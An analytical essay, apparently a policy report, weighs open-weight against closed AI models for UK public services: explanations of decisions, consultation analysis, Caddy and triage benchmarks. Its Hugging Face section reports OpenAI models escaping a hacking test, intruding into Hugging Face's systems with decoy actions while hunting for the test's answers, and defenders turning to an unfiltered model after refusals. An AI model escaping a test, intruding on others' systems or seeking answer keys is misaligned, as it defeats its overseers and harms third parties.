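Murray was answering an MP who had asked how public bodies could explain decisions to citizens when the models behind them are proprietary. Besides the records, he mentioned a government fellowship that promotes explainability through "publicly inspectable models". Researchers can study such models in more depth, but that does little to help someone find out why an agency refused her claim.

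Suppose an agency uses an open-weight model to score requests for emergency payments from 0 to 100, and pays those that score above 70. It turns down a woman whose request scores 60. A neighbouring agency uses the same model but pays requests that score above 50, so it would have paid her. She couldn't learn this by downloading the model, because neither agency's cutoff is in the weights.

Her score also depends on things that the agency holds and the model's developer doesn't:

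- the version it ran, including any fine-tuning or compression
- the instructions it wrote for the model
- the records and documents it supplied with her request
- the settings that control how the software picks each word

An officer may then have overruled the score or approved it without reading the file. The public weights are the same for every claimant, so they can't show which happened in her case.

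Experiments by Zhong and colleagues suggest that even with all this information, an expert could reproduce the score without being able to say why it was 60. The European Commission's *AI Act* says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, and gives an application for public benefits as one example. The right to an explanation requires less, and the agency could meet much of it by telling her that the model scored her request, that the limit was 70, which evidence it considered, and what the officer decided.

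Open weights help her if she disputes that account. If the agency discloses the rest of the information, her own expert can rerun the request with one fact changed at a time, as the council could for its housing applicant, so she doesn't have to rely on the agency's test. This works only if the agency has kept the record of her request. The AI Act requires agencies to keep logs for at least six months, so an agency whose appeals can take a year needs to keep them for longer.

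## For which public uses is an open model's transparency enough?

Most rules on how public bodies use AI apply equally to open and closed models, so each body has to decide for itself how far it can rely on a model's openness. On the common view, it can do so where the risks are known and well safeguarded. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Outsiders can test the model.
2. Competent people have tested it for this kind of use.
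3. The failures they found are the ones that matter in this service.
4. The deployer can run safeguards against those failures.

Publishing the weights makes only the first premise true. The others depend on what people have done since the release.

### Evidence for the four premises

To confirm that outsiders can test a model, the council can download it, repeat a published test with the same settings and see whether the scores match.

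It is harder to show that competent people have tested the model for the council's kind of use. Good evidence would be a report that names the exact version, the task, the source of the test cases and the people who marked the answers. Governments' published tests of open models mostly concern hacking, so few such reports exist for council work. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has built a public-sector benchmark on which smaller models often did about as well as large closed ones such as GPT-4.1, at lower cost. A council could use the results to draw up a shortlist, but it would still not know how any of the models handles a letter about damp.

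A public body has to try the model on its own work to learn whether the published failures matter in its service. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) describes how the Department for Education did this over three months. A central team there writes policy guidance and answers questions from regional officers. The project team built an assistant with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, had officers comment on its answers to old queries, and then improved it. Officers then used the assistant on new queries for a fortnight. It was good at finding the right passage in long guidance but couldn't answer questions that depended on local circumstances. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this, because the guidance didn't contain the necessary facts.

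The public body can test the last premise by feeding known failures into the finished system and counting how many the safeguards stop. It also needs staff to run those safeguards every week, and many smaller bodies lack such staff.

A council can make up for a lack of outside tests by running its own. But most of its confidence then comes from tests it could also run on a closed model, which makes the argument for openness much weaker.

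### When is a risk known, and when is it well safeguarded?

A risk is known when someone has described the failure and the people it could harm, measured how often it happens on local cases, and found that the rate stays about the same over time. Suppose the council's model leaves out an illness in 4 of 200 letters from the archive. The council has described the failure and measured it at 2%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. If it repeats the test in six months and finds eight omissions, it can't tell whether the model is doing worse or the difference is due to chance. It needs larger samples to show that the rate is stable.

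Self-hosting keeps the model the same, but a new damp regulation or a local flood could still bring in letters with complaints unlike those in the test.

Medguard, a research project by the UK government's Incubator for AI (i.AI), is a borderline case of a known risk. The team tested an AI system that looks for unsafe prescriptions in real NHS patient data. According to *Building better frontline services*, experts reviewed 277 cases. The system detected every known prescribing problem but raised false alarms for 17% of patients. It found all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases, mainly because it reasoned poorly about individual patients' circumstances. The team also published 45 detailed case accounts that show where and why the system failed. The risk is well described and has been measured on local cases. But patients' circumstances differ between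 practices, so a surgery with many care-home residents might see a different error rate. Such a surgery would have to repeat the measurement before treating the risk as known.

A risk is well safeguarded when someone has tested its safeguard on real failures, a named person is responsible for it, and people can reverse the outcome before it does lasting harm. A safeguard that catches most failures may be enough for a draft newsletter, because staff can correct the rest later, but it may be too weak for a letter ending someone's tenancy.

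Caddy, an AI assistant for advisers at the charity network Citizens Advice, is a borderline case. A supervisor had to approve each of its drafts before an adviser could use it. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, some advisers wanted to approve drafts themselves in low-risk cases, and the team began to explore this for experienced staff. The adviser would be named as responsible for the answer, and could often ring the client back to correct a mistake. However, someone would have to recognise a case as low-risk before checking the answer, and a question about a late payment can turn out to be about eviction. Citizens Advice could test this by showing experienced advisers a mix of drafts that supervisors had approved and rejected, and counting how many of the rejected ones they caught.

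### Summarising consultation responses

When a government consults the public on a proposal, it may receive thousands of written answers. Analysts read a sample, list themes such as "cost" or "access for disabled people", then record which ones appear in each answer. The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year, some with hundreds of thousands of responses.

Two British tools now do much of this work with language models. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute developed the Consultation Analysis Tool, which has analysed 200,000 responses. They built it with Google Cloud, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. i.AI developed the other tool, Consult. It runs OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to a May 2025 record from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department. Consult first classifies each answer as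 supporting or opposing the proposal. It then extracts themes from batches of answers, merges duplicates, rewords the themes neutrally and assigns them to the answers.

The tools save a great deal of time. In one test, Consult took 3 minutes over work that took people 6 hours.

Some errors are easy to catch. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a council tool whose reports at first did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. Anyone who wanted to know how many residents objected to a housing site would notice the omission, and the team adjusted the settings.

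A missing theme is harder to notice. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compared the tool's themes with those researchers found independently. Without human help, the tool found about 75% of the researchers' themes. The department therefore has staff read a random sample of responses and add any themes the tool missed. The size of the sample determines which missed themes they can find. The table assumes a consultation with 200,000 responses.

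| Share of responses that raise the theme | Number of people | Chance of seeing it in a sample of 150 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | over 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 4,000 | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 53% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 14% | 2,995 |

A sample of 150 is therefore enough for the main themes, but it would probably miss a point that only 200 people raised, even if they were the only ones who lived beside the proposed road. The tool reduces this risk by searching separately for rare themes.

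Errors in assigning themes to answers are the hardest to judge because people also disagree about which themes fit. DSIT's record describes a test in which two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct labels. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% and 73% for the two advisers, who agreed with each other only 62% of the time. The two advisers also made procedural slips, such as skipping an answer, on 29 of 1,200 responses, while Consult made none.

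Evaluators often score this work with F1, which combines the share of the tool's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it found. A perfect score is 1. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, give Consult 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and it ranked the themes in almost the same order as the expert reviewers did. The transport department's tool scored 0.75 when researchers had labelled the answers independently, and 0.93 when reviewers started from the tool's labels and changed those they disagreed with. The higher score probably overstates the tool's accuracy, because any error that a reviewer overlooked counted as correct.

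Errors that all go in the same direction are more serious than random ones, which may hardly affect the ranking of the themes. Suppose 20,000 people respond to a plan for a high street, and 4,000 of them (20%) mention access for disabled people. A quarter of these tell a story instead of naming the issue, such as "Mum can't get her chair past the café tables." If the tool misses half of the stories, it counts only 3,500 people, or 17.5%. Parking, which 18% of respondents complain about, would then wrongly rank above access.

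Nothing in the resulting report would look wrong. A reviewer who read 100 random answers would expect to find two or three with the access label missing, and could easily put these down to ordinary disagreement. The transport department also gives a margin of error for each theme, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. In this example, the margin would run from about 17.0% to 18.0%, which excludes the true figure of 20%. More responses would narrow the margin without moving it closer to the true figure.

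The department looked for bias and found no systematic difference in accuracy between the demographic groups it could observe. This is useful evidence, but a group's average accuracy can hide differences between writing styles, and some people don't state their age or ethnicity. The department suggests that staff need not formally review which themes the tool assigned to each answer, which seems too relaxed to me.

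A slant like the one in the example would show up only in those labels, so staff should check at least a sample of them.

Staff can look for a slant by taking a few hundred answers that name an issue directly, rewriting them as stories and comparing the labels the model gives the two versions. They can do this with a closed model too. They can also run the same answers through two different models and read those on which the models disagree, though this will miss any slant that both models share. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* describes a tool for council officers that makes this comparison practical. The tool can run open-weight models such as gpt-oss and Gemma 3 on local computers, or hosted models on Amazon's cloud.

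A department can correct most errors in this work if it finds them before making its decision, because analysts can fix the instructions and rerun the analysis on the original answers. Checking every answer by hand is less realistic. According to *Consult*, reviewers take a median of 23 seconds per response, and at that pace 200,000 responses would take about 1,280 hours. Planners in Greenwich, London, have only three months to process the responses to their local plan. Errors in the analysis are much harder to correct once a council has adopted a plan.

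### Drafting answers for trained advisers

A supervisor reviews every answer Caddy drafts before it reaches a client. An adviser types in a question, and Caddy searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links to its sources. The supervisor can edit, approve or reject the draft, and the adviser explains the approved answer to the client.

*Caddy* reports that in a randomised trial, 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without changes, and the whole process took about four minutes. The Stanford account attributes the failures partly to vague questions and partly to guidance that did not cover every specialised benefits or debt case. Neither problem was in the model's weights, so experienced advisers were better placed to find them than researchers with a copy of the model.

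The approval rate doesn't show how many wrong drafts the supervisors approved. If 200 of 1,000 drafts need changes and supervisors notice 95% of them, 10 bad answers reach advisers. If they notice only 80%, 40 do. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as others to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they had resolved the client's problem. Both figures rely on the advisers' own judgement, and an adviser can be confident in a wrong answer.

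Supervisors can check a draft against its sources, so they have a good chance of catching an invented rule or an old benefit rate. They are less likely to notice what a draft leaves out. If Caddy's answers about rent arrears never mentioned the local hardship fund, supervisors could approve accurate drafts while thousands of clients missed out on money they could have claimed. Experienced advisers could find such omissions by taking a sample of closed cases, listing everything each client might have claimed, and comparing the list with the advice.

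The supervisor's check is also the slowest part of the process, which creates pressure to remove it. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice defended the check as vital but said the team planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. The Stanford account mentions a future bank of "100% accurate" answers for use without review, perhaps in a chatbot for the public. Many British benefit rates change every April, so an answer that was correct when approved can become wrong. More than 40 Citizens Advice offices now use Caddy, and *Building better frontline services* says it sends answers for human checks "when needed". If this means supervisors see fewer drafts, the earlier results no longer show how safe the service is.

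The Department for Education's experiment suggests that staff can do without a supervisor if they know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer. According to dxw, these are the staff an assistant is most likely to help. Many of Caddy's users are trainees, who often lack that knowledge.

### Open code around a closed model

In July 2025 the UK government announced that Caddy had been "open sourced". The announcement, *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, also launched a fellowship for engineers to build public services with open models. Meta, which publishes such models, gave $1 million towards the fellowship. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Caddy showed how "open AI tools" can boost productivity.

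Caddy's code was open, but Pearson had said in March that the tool ran on Anthropic's Claude, a closed model. Consult's developers also published their code but used GPT-4o, which is closed too. Both tools are evidence that a public body can share software and get useful work from a language model. Because neither used an open model, they provide no evidence that publishing a model's weights made the work safer.

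Open code has its own benefits, because another charity can install Caddy and an outsider can check which sources it searches and when it requests a supervisor's input. The instructions in *Caddy Chatbot* let installers choose from the models on Amazon's Bedrock service, so a charity could change models without rebuilding the tool. But the owners archived that copy of the code in October 2025, and anyone who adopts it has to maintain it.

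The distinction may explain an apparent contradiction in the evidence on how much the government uses open models. The Social Market Foundation (SMF), a cross-party British think tank, argued for them in *Keeping the door open* (Robinson, 2025) after sending freedom-of-information requests to government departments. *Open Source AI Vital to Public Sector Tech Adoption, Says Think Tank* (Quinn) reported that, according to the replies, parts of government, notably DSIT and the Home Office, were using or developing open-source AI, but the Treasury, the Foreign Office and the Cabinet Office had no current or planned uses. Eight days after the SMF published its report, the government announced that a Cabinet Office team was using Caddy for advice on grants. The Cabinet Office's reply and the announcement can both be true if the department did not count open code around a closed model as open-source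 AI.

The SMF wants open models to be "part of the menu" for public bodies. Two of its main arguments are about control. A department that runs a model in a government data centre can keep health and financial records there, and it depends less on one supplier and its charges. The SMF also argues that outsiders who can inspect a model can find its weaknesses sooner and understand its biases better. This again depends on someone looking for the biases that matter to the service.

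According to Quinn, the SMF acknowledges that government funding favours one-off projects, although open models need continuing work. It also acknowledges that poor coordination makes it harder for one department to reuse what another has built, and that the public sector struggles to attract and keep people with the necessary skills. ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI* reports that the government has since set aside 160,000 hours of processor time, worth more than £500,000, for developers who build open-source AI tools for public services. The government also offers some developers mentoring from i.AI. This support makes it cheaper to start a project, but a council would still have to pay someone to maintain the result.

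### Could a closed model with a good contract do as well?

A closed model can provide much of what the SMF hopes to gain from open ones. GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers the public's questions from official guidance, runs on Anthropic's Claude. DSIT says the model is a private instance in the government's own Amazon account, and only people with access to that account can see the data. The government was also able to change suppliers. Earlier versions used OpenAI's models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025).

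Government staff tested GOV.UK Chat without needing its model's weights. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, due to work by the government's data scientists and improvements in the models. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers. One answer in ten was still inaccurate, and no trained adviser checks the answers before users see them. Publishing Claude's weights would not by itself correct those errors.

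A contract can work as well as open weights when the important failures show up in the model's answers and the public body can test for them. The contract should fix the model version for long enough to test and use it, and require notice before the provider changes or withdraws it. It should also let the public body publish its test results and take its records to another supplier. The ODI advises governments against long commitments because models keep overtaking one another on price and performance, so a public body should ask for a long guarantee on the version but keep the right to leave early.

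Small organisations may not have the bargaining power to get such terms. Even central government is in a weak position, according to *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The report found that the public sector depends on a few large technology companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, and that the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with this. Open weights only partly reduce this dependence. The Department for Business and Trade, for example, hosts open models and so depends less on their developers, but it still relies on Amazon's cloud.

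Open weights have a clearer advantage when outsiders may want to repeat the work years later. Suppose a campaign group suspects that a department's analysis played down objections to a new road. If the department has published its code, instructions and settings, along with the responses with names removed, the group can run the same open-weight model and look for the missing objections. It can also reword some of the objections or try another model, without needing permission from the department or the developer. With Consult, the group could get the code but would have to rely on OpenAI or a host to keep offering the same version of GPT-4o.

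The group could not check Caddy's advice this way, because clients' conversations are private and most of what matters happens between the adviser and the client. For that kind of service, a supervisor with time to read the drafts protects clients better than published weights do.

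## Do open models suit high-risk or urgent public uses?

High stakes and urgency cause different problems, and many public uses have only one of them. The common view is that open models don't suit uses that combine the two, such as ambulance dispatch. A dispatcher often can't wait for an answer, whereas a supervisor can spend a few minutes on one of Caddy's drafts because the client can wait.

| | Staff can check the output before acting | Staff must act before normal checking can finish |
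|---|---|---|
| An error does little lasting harm | Drafting a newsletter; grouping comments on a park redesign | Live captions at a council meeting; bus arrival times |
| An error can seriously harm someone | Deciding who is eligible for a benefit; ranking housing applications | Triage of emergency calls; tracing an intruder during a cyberattack |

A wrong decision on benefit eligibility can make someone lose their home, but the decision can usually wait. An officer can spend an hour on the file, ask for a missing payslip and consult a colleague, and the claimant can appeal. These checks work equally well with open and closed models, so high stakes alone don't justify avoiding an open one. The same agency may also hear from a parent who has no money for food tonight, so it should judge urgency case by case.

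Emergency-call triage means deciding which callers need help first and what kind of help to send. Someone can die if the priority is wrong, and the dispatcher has to act on the decision within minutes.

### What a deadline does to human review

Suppose a control room uses a model to suggest a priority for each call. The dispatcher has two minutes to decide, but a nurse needs ten minutes to check the suggestion properly, so the check ends eight minutes too late to inform the decision. Hiring more nurses doesn't shorten the delay. If 20 calls arrive each hour, four nurses can check them all, but each check still takes ten minutes.

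A late check has some value. If the nurse discovers that the model underrated a stroke, she can still send an ambulance, and the patient loses minutes instead of hours, but she will probably be too late for a patient whose heart has stopped.

The control room could cut the check to one minute, but hurried reviewers tend to approve whatever they see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each action as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the workload is high. In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelling data with an AI system's suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Dispatch software that needs one click to accept a priority and four to change it could have the same effect.

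The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites research that clinicians rely too much on AI especially when they are short of time or the case is ambiguous, which is also when they most want help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. The rate was higher among assessments where the advice was wrong, because the 560 also include those where it was right. Time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice misled the experts, but it made their errors larger.

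Doctors do better with more time, though still not perfectly. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 doctors AI recommendations for drug doses in a simulated ward. The doctors had about seven minutes per patient and no time pressure. They saw 76 unsafe recommendations and said they would stop 83% of them. Including cases where the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure to 92%, but a doctor with a two-minute deadline may not have time to find one. The unsafe doses were also extreme, so the doctors would probably have caught fewer subtle errors.

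The screen also showed explanations for each recommendation. Doctors looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but they paid no more attention to the explanations and didn't go back to the patient's chart. A dispatcher with less time seems even less likely to read an explanation.

Time pressure limits automatic safeguards much less, because a filter, fixed rule or probe can run in a fraction of a second if someone has built and tested it beforehand.

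### Urgent repairs and hurried purchases

A service can need an urgent repair even if its decisions aren't urgent. If the benefits assistant gives out wrong appeal deadlines, the agency should act that day, but it can switch the assistant off while it repairs it. An ambulance service can switch off its model only if its dispatchers have another way to set priorities.

An emergency call centre that must answer calls in seconds can still spend six months testing software before adopting it. But Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* that staff shortages encourage centres to introduce AI before anyone has established that it is reliable and fair. They cite a survey of 774 American centres in which one in four dispatch jobs was vacant between 2019 and 2022. The centres with the worst shortages have the strongest reasons to buy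 a model but the fewest people to supervise it.

### Which objections are specific to open models?

The most practical objection to using open models in urgent work is that a developer that publishes weights doesn't have to help an ambulance service when the model fails at night. The provider of a closed model can sell a contract that promises a response within minutes. However, the ambulance service can also pay a hosting company or contractor to support an open model, so it should compare the two contracts. Without such help, it has to repair an open model itself, while users of a closed model have to wait for the provider.

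Responsibility can be unclear as well. Tse and colleagues warn that open-weight models spread "beyond any central point that can take accountability". If one company fine-tunes a model, another compresses it and a third hosts it, each may blame the others when a call gets the wrong priority. This can also happen when a software vendor builds a product on a closed model. Either way, the ambulance service must answer to the caller and meet the legal duties for high-risk systems, so it needs to settle in writing who is responsible for each part.

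Open and closed models can both become unavailable for political reasons. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A month later, Axios reported that the administration was considering a ban on open-source models (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*). A ban wouldn't erase copies organisations already had, though American public bodies might have to stop using theirs. A foreign ambulance service that relied on a hosted American model could lose access overnight.

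The remaining objection is that open models may perform worse. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* compares open and closed models for extracting information from medical texts. It rates the performance of closed models as typically high and that of self-hosted open models as moderate to high, depending on how well the hospital's staff tune them. It rates open models higher for reproducibility, because a hospital can preserve the exact weights, instructions and software. Reproducibility matters for urgent work, where staff rely on tests they ran months earlier.

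### Error rates in triage

In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested six closed and five open-weight models on what to tell a patient who describes symptoms. They built the cases from existing medical conversations and revealed the details in stages. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a routine appointment or send the patient for urgent care. The final test had 269 stages, of which 51 called for urgent care. GPT-5.5 sorted the models' replies into the four categories, and two human reviewers agreed with at least 95% of its judgements on whether a reply recommended urgent care.

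The table gives the results when the models had a short instruction to reply briefly and safely and to state the next step.

| Model | Type | Urgent cases missed | Other cases wrongly treated as urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Closed | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Closed | 19.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight | 19.6% | 6.9% |
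| Mistral Large 3 | Open-weight | 21.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 23.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open-weight | 25.5% | 7.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | Open-weight | 27.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini Pro | Closed | 37.3% | 6.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Open-weight | 56.9% | 0.5% |

On average, the closed models missed 19% of urgent cases and the open-weight models missed 30%, or 24% without HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model. The three models with the fewest misses were all closed, but the best open-weight model did better than two of the closed ones. GPT-5.5 missed five of the 51 urgent cases and Qwen3-32B missed ten, a difference that could be due to chance with so few cases. The comparison also leaves out stronger open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

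Part of the gap comes from how readily each model classifies a case as urgent. Suppose 1,000 people contact a service and 50 of them need urgent care. At these rates, GPT-5.5 would miss 5 of them and send 157 others for urgent care unnecessarily. Qwen3-32B would miss 10 and send 66 unnecessarily. If the extra 91 patients delay ambulances for others, GPT-5.5 might not save more lives, even though it misses fewer urgent cases.

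All the models often failed to ask for more information when that was the right response; they asked only about a third of the time. This matters in a control room because much of a call handler's job is asking follow-up questions.

Closed models don't consistently outperform open ones in studies of real patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' ratings, based on the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, with those of the doctors on duty. DeepSeek v3.1, an open-weight model, gave the same rating as the doctors in 59.4% of cases, while the closed models matched them in 34% to 48%. DeepSeek's figure excludes the 9.6% of patients for whom it gave unusable answers. Counting these as failures lowers its score to about 54%, still ahead of the others. The researchers used the models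 through public interfaces, so they didn't test how reliably a hospital could run one itself. They concluded that none was fit to do triage unsupervised.

Fine-tuning can raise the scores of much smaller models. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, fine-tuned eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on cases from an American hospital. Before fine-tuning, the best model gave the recorded triage level 54% of the time. Afterward, one with 4 billion weights reached 66%. The tuned models did better at triage than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but the researchers didn't tune those two, so the result mainly shows the value of training on local cases. The test was also easier than real triage in that the descriptions of each illness came from discharge notes, which doctors write after treating the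 patient. The researchers excluded patients marked as deceased, so the results may not apply to some of the sickest patients.

Average accuracy can hide unfairness. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) changed the gender and first name in 9,346 emergency records, but not the medical details. This changed the urgency rating in 9.9% of cases for the closed GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for NVIDIA's open Nemotron-3-Super. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently, it gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. For Google's closed Gemini-3-Flash, removing name, age and gender cut the share of changed ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%. Software can remove those details instantly, so this safeguard works even when a dispatcher has only seconds.

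The design of the system can matter more than the choice of model. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 566 invented notes from telephone triage. When they asked it directly what level of care each patient needed, it was right 47% of the time and overrated the urgency in 44% of cases. They then had the model pick the written nursing guideline that fitted the complaint and answer each of its yes-or-no questions. Ordinary software chose the most urgent level of care for which the model had answered "yes". Accuracy rose to 95%, and the share of cases overrated fell to 2%.

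The company that owns the guidelines wrote the test notes, each to fit a particular question, so real calls would be harder. The system also treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent, which is dangerous if a frightened caller forgets to mention chest pain. Still, the improvement is much larger than most of the differences between open and closed models in the other studies. The method needs only the model's answers, so an open model could follow the same guidelines. It also makes review faster, because a nurse can see which question decided the result and may be able to check that one answer within the two minutes.

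### Hugging Face under attack

The strongest counterexample to the common view comes from computer security. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, discovered an intruder in its internal systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and were searching for the test's answers.

Hugging Face didn't know this when it began to investigate. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the intruder had done, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys.

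The company first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on the company's own computers. AI agents using the model reconstructed the order of events, listed the affected passwords and keys, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, this analysis didn't send the logs, or the passwords and keys in them, to another company.

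The company fixed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed passwords. The intruder had taken about 17,600 actions by a later count, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

GLM-5.2 helped because Hugging Face controlled its own copy, so no provider could block a request, and because the model did not refuse to read the logs, just as it had not refused CAISI's exploit-writing tasks. Accepting such requests helped a defender here, but it also makes the model more useful to criminals. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission".

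In its account of the incident, Hugging Face doesn't mention examining GLM-5.2's weights or choosing the model because of outside research into its faults. The incident therefore supports the case for running one's own copy of a model but offers little evidence about the value of transparency.

A closed model without the usual filters might have done the analysis just as well. OpenAI runs a programme that gives vetted security teams access to such models, and it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. A public body that joined in advance might avoid the refusals, but it would still have to send its logs, including any live passwords in them, to OpenAI.

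The evidence comes mainly from Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models and whose chief executive has opposed restrictions on them. Press reports of the refusals rely on its account. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face started its investigation with open models, but not that other providers had blocked its requests. Hugging Face doesn't name those providers or say how many events GLM-5.2 misread. Some reports credit GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face's own account mentions it only for the later analysis.

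*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but argues that banning them would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had failed it. Sherman overlooks American open-weight models such as gpt-oss, although they might have done the work less well. A defender can reduce the danger from a backdoor by running the model on machines with no outside connection, as long as staff check important findings against the original logs.

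A council under cyberattack would face much the same problem as Hugging Face, probably with fewer experts and less hardware. The case is less relevant to an ambulance service, where a dispatcher has two minutes to make a decision that may be impossible to undo. Hugging Face had hours, its staff could check the model's timeline against the log, and they lost only a little time if they replaced a password unnecessarily.

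Based on its experience, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", but it says the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

### What an urgent service has to arrange beforehand

Before an ambulance service relies on any model, open or closed, it has to test the model, arrange for an engineer to be available and establish who may overrule it. Staff have no time to do this during a two-minute decision.

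Testing should use recordings of the service's own calls, with personal details removed, and give most weight to calls where a mistake would be serious. If the model underrates none of 300 randomly chosen urgent calls, the service can be 95% confident that the model underrates at most about 1% of such calls. Unclear calls need particular attention because they seem more open to bias. Guey's team gave 11 open and closed models the same police calls with and without details such as a suspect's race or religious dress. These details often changed the priority the models assigned when the danger was unclear, but made little difference when it was obvious. The results also varied between English and Chinese, so a service that takes calls in several languages has to test the model in each.

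The tests should also record refusals and delays. Emergency calls describe stabbings, overdoses and suicide attempts, and a safety filter might block some of them. A model that usually answers in three seconds may sometimes take ninety, which would use up most of the dispatcher's time. Once the model has passed, the service can run it alongside the dispatchers for a few months without showing them its suggestions, then compare the two sets of decisions.

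The service could test how staff respond when the model is wrong by repeating the intensive-care experiment under a time limit, with wrong priorities planted in practice calls. Suppose the model underrates 10% of urgent calls and dispatchers correct 60% of these errors in time. Then 4% of urgent callers would still get too low a priority. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often the service underrates urgent calls without the model. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of field triage that found rates of 14% to 34%, but the service should measure its own rate in the same way as the model's.

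The service needs a fallback for when the model gives no answer, gives an unusable one or has to be switched off. The simplest is the printed or computerised questions that dispatchers already use, as long as they practise with them often enough to stay quick. A second computer also helps. A computer that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year, while two that fail independently would be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. Computers that share a power supply won't fail independently, and a second copy of the same model will make the same mistakes.

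A service can reduce shared failures by running an open model on its own machines alongside a closed one hosted by a provider. The local model keeps working if the internet connection fails or the provider cuts off access, and the hosted model keeps working if the local hardware breaks. The service then has to test and pay for both, which a small one may not be able to afford.

Somebody also has to be available at all hours to fix the system. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness. An on-call rota is cheaper but slower, so the fallback has to last until the engineer arrives. Several ambulance services could share a team, or a contractor could provide one. Either way, the services and the team should have tested the agreed response time at night. A service that can't arrange this shouldn't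 host its own model for emergency calls. A closed provider will maintain the model, but the service still needs someone who can restore its own software and connections.

Finally, a person should decide on any irreversible action. For medical calls, the model could raise a call's priority without approval, because a dispatcher can usually recall an ambulance. It should never lower a priority or end a call without a person's approval. The service would have to limit how often the model can raise priorities, or false alarms could tie up every ambulance.

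The same rule could be dangerous for the police, because a higher priority may send armed officers to someone's door. Dispatchers can recall officers who are on their way, but they can't undo a shooting, so any armed response should need approval from a person who has the time, information and authority to refuse it. If there isn't time for that, the model shouldn't make the decision, whether or not its weights are public.
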